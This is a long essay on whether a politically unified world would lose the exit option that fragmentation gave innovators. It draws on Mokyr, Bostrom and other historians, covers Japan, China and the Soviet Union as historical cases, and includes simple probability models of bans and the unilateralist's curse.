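# Would a politically unified world lose the exit option that protected innovation?

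## The argument from political fragmentation and what it says about a unified world

Since the fall of Rome, Europe has nearly always had many rulers at once, while China has had a single ruler for long stretches. Many economic historians think this difference helps explain why sustained technological growth began in Europe. They argue that no European ruler could stop a new idea everywhere, because a thinker or inventor silenced by one prince could continue working under another, and that a prince who silenced too many of them risked falling behind his neighbours. This is the fragmentation thesis, the claim that division into competing states protected and encouraged innovation, above all in early modern Europe (roughly 1500 to 1800).

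If the thesis is at least partly right, a world in which borders no longer matter might stop innovating, and it is unclear what would start innovation again. People have serious reasons for wanting such a world, or some part of it. A world government might end war, and a treaty that binds every country might keep a dangerous technology out of everyone's hands. But a rule that applies everywhere also removes the exit option, which is the ability of people, firms or ideas blocked in one jurisdiction to continue in another. If the rule is a mistake, no neighbouring country is free to ignore it and do better.

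### From Hume to Scheidel

The thesis goes back to the eighteenth century. David Hume argued in a 1742 essay that small neighbouring states favour learning because borders limit both political power and intellectual authority. A great reputation can overawe people much as a king can, but neighbours who trade with and envy one another examine foreign opinions closely before accepting them, so a fashionable error is challenged in some state. Immanuel Kant's "Idea for a Universal History" (1784) emphasised competition for power. Kant argued that no state could let its internal culture slacken without losing influence over the others, and that a ruler who restricted his citizens' liberty damaged trade and so weakened himself abroad. Ambition would therefore lead rulers to concede liberty. The economic historian Joel Mokyr quotes both passages in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*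 (2005), along with one from Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome's decline. Gibbon counted twelve kingdoms, three republics and many smaller states in the Europe of his day and thought that their rivalry sped up progress in knowledge and industry.

Eric Jones gave the idea its modern form in *The European Miracle* (1981), calling it the "states system". In his account, states compete like firms for taxpayers and talented subjects, and a ruler who overtaxes or harasses such people loses them to another state. Karayalçin (2004), who modelled this competition for a mobile tax base formally, credits Jones with the first full, though informal, account of it.

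Mokyr is not satisfied with the fiscal version. Britain was among the most successful economies in Europe and also among the most heavily taxed, so low taxes cannot be the main explanation. He argues that fragmentation mattered because nobody could impose an orthodoxy on the whole continent. A heretic could be suppressed for good only if every authority that might shelter him agreed on what counted as heresy and acted together, and in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries they were far from doing so. Even the reactionaries quarrelled. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs, the main Catholic power, and denounced as a heretic the cardinal who was leading the Catholic reaction in England. Mokyr describes the result as a coordination failure in the suppression of innovation.

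Tolerance plays a surprisingly small part in this account. Britain and the Netherlands were relatively tolerant, yet Thomas Hobbes and Hugo Grotius fled hostile governments there and took refuge in Paris, while the Frenchman René Descartes lived for many years in the Netherlands. Books crossed borders too. In a later VoxEU column, Mokyr describes how printers in Protestant cities published Galileo's works after they were banned in Italy, with the *Dialogo* appearing in Strasbourg in 1635 and the *Discorsi* in Leiden in 1638.

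The most ambitious version of this argument is Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019), which Koyama (2021) reviews at length in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*. Scheidel considers it decisive that nobody rebuilt a Europe-wide empire, whereas China reunified in the sixth century after a long period of division. He traces parliaments, independent cities and the overseas voyages to the absence of such an empire, and he treats a fragmented, competitive state system as a necessary condition of Western Europe's later rise.

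### Rivalry and exit

These writers treat two different mechanisms as one. The first is rivalry, which forces rulers to keep up with their neighbours or lose wealth, territory or standing. Kant's 1784 argument relies almost entirely on rivalry. So does a modern example that Mokyr gives in *Creative Forces* (1993), an essay for the American magazine Reason. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by paying for research, which did not require anyone to emigrate.

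Exit helps people whom a ruler has blocked. They leave, or send their manuscripts abroad, and the work continues whether or not any government feels competitive pressure. Exit and competition between states reinforce each other, since a ruler has more to fear from a departing engineer when a rival is waiting to employ him. But either can exist without the other. A world federation whose provinces wrote their own laws and let people move freely would keep a kind of exit without any rival states. If a treaty banned one line of research in every country, states would be as competitive as before, but the researchers would have nowhere to go.

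The term "exit" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and complain, petition, vote or organise (voice). A credible threat to leave makes complaints harder to ignore, but exit can also weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and Hirschman suspected that the lorries were part of the reason, because the customers most likely to complain had taken their freight elsewhere. His theory therefore has no simple implication for a unified world. Reformers could no longer threaten to leave, but those who would otherwise have left would still be there to press for change, with voice as their only means.

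### An old worry about a single ruler

In the third chapter of his history, Gibbon wrote that the victim of a modern tyrant would easily find "a secure refuge" and a new fortune in a happier country, but the victim of a Roman emperor had no other country to go to. In words that Mokyr quotes, "the empire of the Romans filled the world", and Gibbon described that world as a prison for the emperor's enemies.

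That passage concerns tyranny, but Gibbon did not think good rulers would solve the problem. He admired the emperors of the second century more than almost any other rulers in history, yet he blamed the long peace and uniform government of their time for "a slow and secret poison" that reduced minds to a common level and extinguished genius (quoted in the online selection *The "Best of" Edward Gibbon's Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, 1996).

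Kant argued for peace among nations in "Toward Perpetual Peace" (1795), but he preferred many independent states, even with the constant danger of war between them, to their fusion under one power that had outgrown the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The peace he wanted rested on a balance of vigorous competitors, ideally in a federation. The oppression and subsequent chaos he feared differ from permanent stagnation.

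In the 1993 essay, Mokyr argued that growth under a single world government, however kind and wise, would eventually give way to stagnation. His main reason is what he calls Cardwell's Law, after the British historian Donald Cardwell, which says that a society left to itself stays technologically creative only for a short time. In *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress* (1994), he blames groups that expect to lose from an innovation and try to use the political system to suppress it. In a divided world this need not stop progress overall, because other societies can take the lead, as they did when the Dutch lost it. With one set of institutions everywhere, no other society could take over.

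Mokyr offers as evidence two empires whose subjects could regard them as the whole world. Rome was surprisingly uncreative in technology, and China fell behind in its last imperial centuries, as its defeat in the Opium Wars exposed. Two cases are limited evidence, and the Chinese one is complicated by work Koyama cites from Tonio Andrade, who points out that before 1683 China was often divided and often at war. Mokyr's essay is better read as a forecast based on a plausible mechanism than as an empirical finding.

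### Why other divided regions did not take off

Fragmentation alone was not enough to produce Europe's growth. Mokyr himself raises this objection in his VoxEU column, noting that the Indian subcontinent and the Middle East were divided for much of their history, and Africa more so, without anything like Europe's growth.

His answer is that Europe combined divided politics with a shared market for ideas. He describes this market in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth* (2006) as a setting where people with new ideas try to persuade others, who choose among rival claims, and where ideally no belief is beyond challenge. The market's size matters because a treatise on astronomy takes the same effort to write whether ten people read it or ten thousand. The manufacturer Matthew Boulton made the same point about steam engines in 1769, when he told James Watt that making them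 for only three counties was not worth his while, but making them for all the world was. Scholars in small, isolated states would have had little reason to write. European scholars shared Latin and a church inheritance, had the printing press and an improving post, and wrote for the whole continent.

Mokyr takes the general principle from Jean Baechler, another early proponent of the thesis. In a world of small sealed islands, nobody would recover the cost of an invention, and in a single empire there would be too little competition. The best arrangement lies in between, with a market for ideas "much larger than the unit of control". A unified world would gain the largest possible market, but its unit of control would be just as large.

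This reply answers the simplest form of the objection, but it does not settle how much fragmentation contributed. Koyama, who has argued for its importance in his own research, says that historians still cannot quantify the effect, and that most of them have compared Europe with China and looked much less closely at India and the Middle East. Studying those regions would help test whether the lack of a market for ideas was really what set them apart from Europe.

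### Four degrees of unity

"A unified world" can mean several things, and they do not all close the exit in the same way.

The strongest form of political unity is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could qualify. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a government, if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values. One disadvantage he lists is that the ways other states ordinarily limit the damage when one state fails would not work in a bad singleton.

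A world government is a political authority with final legal and coercive power over the whole Earth. It may not be a singleton. Bostrom notes that a government of the Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach, and a weak world government might be unable to prevent a province from seceding. In either case, some exit option remains. A world government might also leave much power to its parts. That matters because, as Mokyr stresses, much of Europe's fragmentation was inside its states, where universities, boroughs and guilds had their own jurisdictions.

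A binding global agreement on one technology leaves states independent in everything else. A scientist can still emigrate, but no country will let her do the forbidden work unless its government withdraws from the agreement or cheats on it.

Regulatory convergence is the loosest of the four. National rules become alike, by treaty or by imitation, without a common government. Where countries only imitate each other, any of them could change its rules without breaking a commitment, so exit remains legally possible but is missing in practice. Mokyr's 1993 essay also discusses this case. He worried about the coordination of laws and institutions, though he did not object to free trade or free movement. He thought that France and Germany, by growing more alike within the European Community, might suffer unexpected harm in the long run. He preferred a handful of large, open blocs that stayed distinct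 and competed peacefully.

The case for unity and the case against it both rest on the ability to coordinate. According to Bostrom, the one thing that all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Europe's heretics survived because the authorities of their day could not coordinate to suppress them. A unified world that can reliably stop every laboratory from building a weapon can use the same means to stop any other work they do.

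### Slower growth, a long halt and permanent stagnation

"Stagnation" needs the same treatment, because the possible losses differ enormously in size.

The mildest outcome is slower growth, with innovation continuing at a lower rate than in a divided world. Output that grows by 2 per cent a year increases about sevenfold in a century, while at 1 per cent it does not quite triple. The difference is a large loss to everyone alive during that century, but the slower world still reaches the sevenfold level about a hundred years later.

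In a long halt, significant technological progress stops for generations or centuries and then resumes. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but progress never resumes.

History provides some evidence on the first two and very little on the third. According to Mokyr, people living outside the Roman Empire rescued it from complete stasis, and foreign power ended China's isolation. We have no example of such a period running its course without interruption by outsiders, so we cannot tell from the historical record whether a unified world would recover by itself.

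Stagnation would be permanent only if the world order lasted and never let progress restart. Bostrom thinks such an order could last, since surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable. But he warns against assuming that a singleton must have the rigidity and lack of imagination that people associate with large bureaucracies, so innovation could continue under a stable world order.

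### How strong a thesis the question requires

Fragmentation was not sufficient for innovation, since India and the Middle East were also fragmented and sustained growth did not begin there. Scheidel argues that it was necessary, a view historians still take seriously, but his claim is about how sustained growth began. It does not imply that growth would stop if fragmentation ended now. Mokyr himself describes knowledge-driven growth as self-propelling once it is under way, provided that the market for ideas stays open and competitive.

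Concern about a unified world requires a much weaker claim than either of these claims. The exit option need only have helped blocked ideas survive by giving them somewhere else to go, so that closing every alternative at once would, other things being equal, leave more good ideas blocked for longer. The printing history of Galileo's books is decent evidence for this, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be today. Other things would also not be equal, since a unified world would avoid the wars that came with Europe's divisions and might find other ways to protect people with unwelcome ideas.

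## How rival states correct a society that has stopped innovating

Other states can save a blocked inventor or a banned book, and they can also disturb a society that has stagnated as a whole. Bostrom names five ways this may happen. Competitors may overtake the stagnant state. They may invade it or intervene in its affairs. Some of its people may emigrate. Science and technology may filter in from abroad. More successful societies may give its reformers or revolutionaries a model to follow.

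Bostrom lists these channels in a few sentences and does not examine how well each one works. The historical record is mixed. Western powers put pressure on both Japan and China in the mid-nineteenth century. Japan had a new government committed to reform within fifteen years, while China took about sixty years to begin anything comparable.

### The five channels

Being overtaken by rival states puts pressure on a society's rulers to accept new technology. The threatened groups behind Cardwell's Law press rulers to keep it out, and rulers may have their own reasons to agree. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that elites who fear losing power sometimes block economic development, and they interpret the conduct of the landed aristocracy in nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary this way. In their model, an external threat can weaken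 the motive to block. A ruler who might lose a war has a reason to accept railways and factories he would otherwise dislike. Pressure from rivals can take decades to build, and it fails if rulers don't notice it or think they can survive it.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for such pressure worldwide by comparing how fast countries adopted new technologies with how concentrated power was among states. They followed twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, through nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. Their measure of concentration is 0 when every state has an equal share of the world's military, industrial and demographic resources, and 1 when one state has everything. When concentration was one standard deviation below average (0.24 instead of 0.28), countries increased their use of new technologies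 by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26, or 31 per cent faster. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption. But there were only a few large shifts in world power in those two centuries, so it is hard to rule out other causes that changed at the same time. The study also covers only the adoption of technology, not its invention.

Intervention is quicker and less predictable. Foreign governments act for their own reasons, such as trade or territory, whether or not the target is stagnant. A fleet can force a treaty on a country within months. Intervention can also end the state. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) points out that Korea, Vietnam and the sultanate of Sulu had long histories as states and lost their independence to colonial powers.

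Emigrants need only a way out and a country that will let them in. They can leave within days of a persecution and take their work with them. Their departure is much less certain to reform the country they left, because the people who go are often those who would have complained, as Hirschman observed of the Nigerian railways' customers. A government can also shut the border. More than two million people had left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the wall stood for twenty-eight years.

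Traders, translators, students and spies bring in foreign technology, usually over decades. They achieve little if nobody at home can read the manuals, or if the foreigners who have the technology agree to withhold it. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology in the middle of the Cold War.

A foreign model leads to reform only if people inside the stagnant society use it to argue for change. Their opponents may say that the foreigners succeeded for other reasons or that the same methods would not work at home. Reformers often have to wait for a military defeat or a new leader before anyone in power listens, so the delay can last a few years or several generations.

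### Japan from closure to reform

In the 1630s Japan's military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, cut off most contact with the outside world, largely from fear of Christianity and foreign influence. An edict of 1635 closed off emigration by making it a capital offence for Japanese people to go abroad or to return. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639, and in 1641 it moved the Dutch traders to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. After that, only Dutch and Chinese ships could use the port. These restrictions let in very little Western technology. According to Koyama and colleagues, the shogunate enforced the policy with relative ease until the 1850s because no serious foreign threat appeared.

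Japan did loosen some of its own restrictions during that time. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban on Western books that had nothing to do with Christianity. Scholars then began to study European science through Dutch, a field called *rangaku*, or "Dutch learning". In 1771 a few physicians compared the plates in a Dutch anatomy book with a dissected body, found them accurate, and published a translation in 1774. Others took up astronomy, geography and gunnery. No foreign power forced Yoshimune to relax the ban, so a closed society can correct some of its mistakes by itself, but the books these scholars learned from still came from abroad.

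The Japanese economy had also continued to develop. Sng and Moriguchi found that Tokugawa rulers taxed more heavily and provided more public goods than China's rulers did, and they suggest that this helped Japan cope with the West after 1850. Tokugawa Japan is therefore better evidence about a society that shut itself off from the technological frontier than about one that stopped developing.

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed an American squadron into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports or risk war. The shogunate knew that a small British force had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and it gave in. In later treaties it gave up the right to set its own tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese law.

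Most of the people who acted on this humiliation were outside the shogun's government. The shogun ruled only about 15 per cent of the country directly. Some 260 local lords ruled the rest, with their own armies, taxes and legal codes, and Koyama and colleagues describe Tokugawa Japan as closer to a league of small states than to a single state. Western warships had bombarded two of the larger domains, Satsuma and Choshu, in 1863 and 1864. Together with Saga and Tosa, these domains overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and returned power, at least formally, to the Meiji emperor. They had campaigned on expelling the foreigners, but once in office they took up the Westernisation that the shogunate had begun in its last years.

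Reform then moved very fast. In 1871 the new government abolished the domains, a step that *Nippon.com*'s article *Japan's Industrial Revolution* likens to a coup d'état. By 1873 the government had also introduced a new currency, a land tax, public education and universal conscription. After American pressure started the process, domains that the shogunate could not control completed it. If the shogun had ruled a fully unified Japan, Perry might have found the same weak government but nobody able to replace it.

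Industry took longer. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, show that in 1883, thirty years after Perry, primary products still made up 80 per cent of Japan's exports. The share of manufactures then tripled in thirteen years. They attribute much of this rise to translation. In 1870, after a century and a half of Dutch learning, a Japanese manufacturer had almost no technical books to read in his own language. Of the technical books the researchers found in library catalogues, 84 per cent were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese even lacked words for the new machines. The government commissioned dictionaries and paid for translations on a large scale, and by 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

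To test this explanation, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much the new technology could help each industry by measuring how closely the wording of its English manuals matched that of British patents. Japanese exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster in industries one standard deviation higher on this measure, but only once the books were available in Japanese. Countries without such books showed no similar pattern on average. The timing fits this explanation, but the Japanese state was changing many other things in the same decades, and the researchers describe technical books as probably necessary but not sufficient.

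### China after 1842

Outside pressure alone was not enough to bring reform, since China came under it before Japan did but did not reform first. The Treaty of Nanking, which ended the first Opium War in 1842, gave Hong Kong to Britain and opened Shanghai and other ports, eleven years before Perry reached Japan. The Qing dynasty then fought the huge Taiping Rebellion (1850–64), lost a second war to Britain and France (1856–60), and ceded some 600,000 square kilometres to Russia in 1858.

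China responded with the Self-Strengthening Movement of 1861 to 1895, in which officials built arsenals, shipyards, naval academies and schools for translators. But the programme consisted mainly of Western weapons and the industries that supported them, and it included nothing like Japan's reforms of land and schooling. In 1877, amid local unrest, the authorities tore down China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line near Shanghai.

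China delayed even though it had capable reformers. A review of Peer Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence* gives the example of Li Hongzhang, a leading provincial official who wanted to develop the economy much as Japan's leaders did. Ordinary Japanese people were no keener on change than ordinary Chinese people. Peasants and samurai both rebelled against the Meiji reforms, but the government crushed the revolts. The Qing court more often gave way to popular protest, and it encouraged scholars to attack powerful provincial reformers whom it feared as rivals.

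Koyama and colleagues trace the difference between China and Japan to size. In their model a country is a line, and a state's power is greatest at its base and weakens steadily with distance. When a serious threat comes from only one end, a single government can place its base nearby, as China's rulers did by governing from Beijing, close to the nomads of the northern steppe. When threats come from both ends, a single government has to defend the whole line. The power it needs at its base grows with the country's length, and the cost of that power grows with the square of the length. A country of Japan's size can afford this, and once its state is strong enough for defence, further reform costs fairly little. A country of China's size does better to hand power to its regions, but those regions might break away, so the centre hesitates over whether to give them that power.

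They built the model with these two countries in mind, so its fit to them is only weak evidence for it, and they do not claim that it explains every case. The model also leaves out the distrust between the Manchu court and its Han Chinese subjects. Still, it offers a reason why the same kind of threat could speed up reform in one country and paralyse another.

The defeat that changed Chinese minds was by Japan, which won the war of 1894–95, took Taiwan and imposed a large indemnity. The British could seem too foreign to imitate, but Japan was a familiar neighbour that had faced the same Western powers and transformed itself within a generation, so its example was much harder to dismiss. From 1901 the Qing court announced reforms of government, the army and education modelled on those of Meiji Japan. They included provincial assemblies, which helped bring down the dynasty when they declared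 independence from it in 1911. For years afterwards, China was fragmented and often at war.

### The Soviet Union and the comparison with the West

Soviet leaders compared their country with the West long before the comparison worked against them. "We are 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries," Joseph Stalin said in 1931, in a speech that Milner and Solstad quote, and he gave the country ten years to catch up or go under. In 1961 the Communist Party promised that Soviet output per head would pass that of the United States by 1970, which gave Soviet citizens a standard by which to judge the Party.

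By the 1970s Soviet growth was slowing and the state was importing large amounts of American grain. Soviet engineers had been copying IBM computers since the late 1960s, but copying older machines kept them behind the people designing the next ones. Restrictions on travel and information hid much of the gap from ordinary citizens, but less of it from officials who went abroad. Mikhail Gorbachev had travelled in Western Europe before he became leader in 1985, and his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Boris Yeltsin visited a Houston supermarket in 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves made him despair for the Soviet people.

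No foreign army invaded the Soviet Union, although the arms race with the United States was a heavy burden. People who knew how the rest of the world lived, including some at the top of the party, stopped believing in the system they ran. This was one of several causes of the Soviet collapse, and historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with falling oil prices, nationalism in the republics and Gorbachev's decisions. Comparison with richer countries also took decades to bring change, even though the gap in living standards was obvious to informed people. It still has not done so in North Korea. A far richer country with the same language lies just across the border, but the government has survived by controlling what its people can see and where they can go.

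### The price of correction

Britain wanted trade and Russia wanted land, and both took what they could. None of the foreign powers in these cases set out to cure stagnation. China lost territory and control over its own tariffs half a century before it began thorough reform. Japan went through bombardment and civil war before it reformed, and the new government then put down uprisings of as many as 100,000 farmers and often executed their leaders.

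Reformed Japan also became a danger to its neighbors. It annexed Korea in 1910 and began a full-scale invasion of China in 1937, in a war that killed many millions. The industrial and military strength that had made Japan a persuasive model for Chinese reformers later made that invasion possible. Mokyr writes in his VoxEU column that scholars seem to agree that the benefits of a competitive state system outweighed its drawbacks in the very long run. That may be true of growth in Europe, but the people harmed by these corrections often didn't share in the later gains.

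### What is left when there is no outside

*Why safety is not safe*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, raises the same worry as Mokyr about a world with no other society to take over when one stops innovating. It argues that "the saving grace has always been the outside" and that globalisation may soon leave no outside. How much this matters depends on which of the five channels need another society that still exists and is independent.

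Overtaking and foreign intervention disappear completely. The model that Milner and Solstad use makes it possible to follow the effect. A government chooses how strongly to support a new technology, a number *s* between 0 and 1. Established firms lose from the technology and consumers gain. All three also want the country to come through disputes with other states, and technology improves its chances. In equilibrium the government chooses the *s* that maximises

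3*V*(*s*; τ) + *g*<sub>f</sub>(*s*) + *g*<sub>c</sub>(*s*)

Here *V* is the value of doing well in foreign disputes, which counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers each care about it. τ is how competitive the international system is, and the last two terms are the technology's effects on firms and on consumers. If no other states exist, the chance of a foreign dispute is zero and *V* drops out, leaving only the domestic interests. Support for the technology then falls, but not necessarily to zero, because consumers may gain more than firms lose.

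We cannot use the same study's statistics to estimate how far it would fall. Concentration stayed between 0.22 and 0.42 throughout the period, whereas a world in which one state held everything would score 1. Extending the fitted line to 1 implies that the use of new technology would shrink by nearly a fifth every year, which is absurd.

A world government would have no foreign enemy to discourage it from blocking new technology. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites block development only when they face little political competition and also fear losing power, and a very secure elite has little reason to do so. The worrying case is therefore a world government whose rulers fear challengers at home. There would still be some chances for change from within, such as the death of a leader, which the economist Bryan Caplan thinks has often softened totalitarian regimes.

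If provinces keep their own laws, innovators can still move between them, which is a weaker form of emigration. Bostrom notes that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. But if a prohibition applies everywhere, innovators must either give up the work or hide it.

A society can learn foreign technology from living rivals or from written records. Much of what Japanese manufacturers needed in the 1880s was already in print, and a book remains useful after the society that produced it has gone. A stagnant world with good libraries could therefore recover techniques it had neglected, though some practical skills die with the people who have them, as may have happened in isolated Tasmania. But its libraries could not supply new inventions, which Japan could keep borrowing because Europeans and Americans kept producing them. A shared fear of colonisation also gave Japan's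 leaders a reason to pay for translations, and old books would not provide such a reason.

With no foreign rivals, people in a unified world could compare their society only with past ones. Past societies can still inspire change. Renaissance scholars drew on a Roman world that had ended a thousand years earlier, and the Meiji leaders presented their revolution as the restoration of an ancient monarchy. People in a stagnant world could likewise read that their ancestors had seen faster progress and ask why it had ended. Their rulers could answer that times had changed, or restrict access to the archives. Yeltsin could compare Moscow's shops with Houston's in the same year, but a historical example cannot show people what they would be achieving now under different rules.

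Under a binding treaty on a single technology, the channels still work against general stagnation. But if every country complies, none can pull ahead in the forbidden field, and there is no foreign version to copy. If the treaty took effect before anyone had built the technology, there would be no memory of it either, and critics of the ban would have to argue from estimates of what the technology might have done.

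## Why the number of independent decisions matters

All five channels of correction require at least one society to have decided differently from the rest. Whether any does depends on how many societies decide and whether they decide separately. A small model shows how much these two factors matter. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how real governments behave.

### One ban or fifty

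Suppose a new technology is useful but alarming, and each of *n* states bans it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The probability that all of them ban it is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.9, a single world authority would ban the technology everywhere 90 per cent of the time. Ten separate states would all ban it 35 per cent of the time, and fifty would all ban it only 0.5 per cent of the time.

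The fifty governments are no more tolerant than the single authority. The technology just gets fifty chances instead of one, as Mokyr's heretics did.

When more states decide independently, the first ban also ends sooner. Suppose every state has banned the technology and each independently lifts its ban at a rate of 1 per cent a year, because a minister retires or new evidence comes in. A single authority would take 100 years on average to lift its ban. The first of ten states would take 10 years on average, and the first of fifty would take 2. The single authority would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping its ban for more than a century, and a 5 per cent chance of keeping it for more than three centuries. When one of fifty states lifts its ban, the ban continues in the other forty-nine, but they can now see how the technology works in practice.

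### States that copy one another

Independence is the weakest assumption here. Governments read the same studies and watch each other. The simplest way to include this is to suppose that with probability *c* all states copy one decision, and that otherwise they decide separately. The chance of a universal ban becomes

*c*·*p* + (1 − *c*)·*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

With *c* = 0.5 and fifty states, the chance of a universal ban is about 45 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent without copying. Adding states would hardly lower it, because the first term does not contain *n*. A thousand states that copied half the time would still all ban the technology about 45 per cent of the time. Fifty such states provide only about as much protection against a universal ban as seven or eight that decide independently. Even if states copied just one time in ten, the chance of a universal ban would be over 9 per cent.

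Copying also makes it more likely that every state permits the technology. With *c* = 0.5, the chance of this rises from almost zero to 5 per cent, while the chance that some states permit it and others ban it falls from over 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. *Putting all eggs in one basket* (2024) proves a similar result for an attacker who wants to disable two enemy networks. Loading both weapons onto the same missiles makes it more likely that both networks go down and also more likely that neither does, but less likely that exactly one does. For states, the mixed outcome is the valuable one because it lets people compare the two policies.

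Statisticians can measure the same problem in expert advice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that experts whose errors are correlated provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, give their formula: *J* experts with correlation ρ between each pair are worth *J*/[1 + (*J* − 1)ρ] independent experts. They also describe an exercise in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages. The average correlation between them was 0.60, so by the formula the thirteen were worth fewer than two independent experts.

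In the copying model, *c* is also the correlation between any two states' decisions. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula would therefore count fifty states as about two independent ones, not seven or eight. The figures differ because Clemen and Winkler were asking how accurate the average of many opinions is, whereas an exit option needs only one state to decide differently. Fifty governments can give a blocked inventor several real chances even if averaging their opinions would add little accuracy.

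Copying can be reasonable. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who have private information and also watch what others do. When someone sees another person make the same choice in every period, they reasonably take this as evidence for the choice and become more likely to make it too. Similarly, a government that sees forty others ban something may infer that each has evidence for a ban, although most of them may have made the same inference from each other's bans.

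### The unilateralist's curse

Now suppose the technology is harmful, and each of fifty states independently has a 99 per cent chance of abstaining. At least one state will still adopt it about 39 per cent of the time, whereas a single authority with the same chance of abstaining would adopt it 1 per cent of the time.

| Number of states | All ban a useful technology, deciding separately | All ban it, copying half the time | Average wait for the first to reopen | At least one adopts a harmful technology |
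|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 100 years | 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% | 10 years | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 45% | 2 years | 39% |

The last column is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In the paper's example, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and releases them, so the planet cools. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a couple of dozen rabbits into Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

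In their model an initiative has a true value *V*\*, and each of *N* agents sees *V*\* plus a random error. Each goes ahead if the value looks positive. When *V*\* is really negative, a given agent misjudges it with probability

*q* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)

where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and at least one agent goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a lone agent goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four agents the chance is about half, and with fifty it is close to certainty. Every agent in the model wants what is best for everyone, and none is biased. The trouble is that the most optimistic agent decides for all of them, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Selfish states would make matters worse, since they might go ahead even when they knew that others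 would lose.

When the initiative is good, the same tendency does no harm, because someone nearly always goes ahead even if several agents are too cautious. This is how exit helps innovation, but it unavoidably brings the risk that someone will go ahead with a bad initiative.

The curse also works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic agent then decides. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same with the sign changed. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A world body that required fifty states to approve each new technology would block a good one 39 per cent of the time, even if each state independently had a 99 per cent chance of approving it.

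### Remedies, and what they do to exit

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in such situations should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways of doing this.

Agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail because people often still disagree after hearing the same facts, and because releasing the information may itself be the dangerous step.

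An agent can also correct its own estimate, as careful bidders do at auctions. The winner of an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize, so they bid below their estimates. A state considering releasing sulphate particles should likewise ask what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has looked at it and declined. In a worked example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. This remedy keeps the decisions separate and only raises the estimate needed to act, but it requires a government to doubt its own judgment when it feels surest.

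Agents can also defer to a group decision while keeping their private opinions. They might follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, guess how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to halt recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and settled on guidelines for resuming. Bostrom and colleagues note that following national law does not solve the international problem, because the country with the most favorable view of the project is the most likely to allow it.

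Voting works very well against the harmful technology in the table because the majority overrules the few states that misjudge it. If each of fifty states judges it correctly with probability 0.99, a majority will practically never adopt it. But each state bans the useful technology with probability 0.9, so the chance that a majority permits it is far below one in a billion, and the ban also binds the states that would have permitted it. The historical case for exit consists largely of this second kind of error, in which most authorities wrongly rejected an idea.

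Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have helped in the past, since dissenters began much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes a 2013 draft of their paper in which they allowed that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. They reply that successful mavericks are easier to remember than failed ones, and that scholars used to be so deferential that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Modern science rewards originality, so the same push may now be too much.

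The essay answers that punishment, loyalty and conformity still hold people back, and that in most fields acting alone does far more good than harm. Some commenters replied that technology increasingly has irreversible worldwide effects, so a good record under older technology is a poor guide. Both sides may be right about different technologies. The essay makes an exception for weapons, where it calls for arguments about specific harms instead of a general rule of deference.

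### Where one state is not enough

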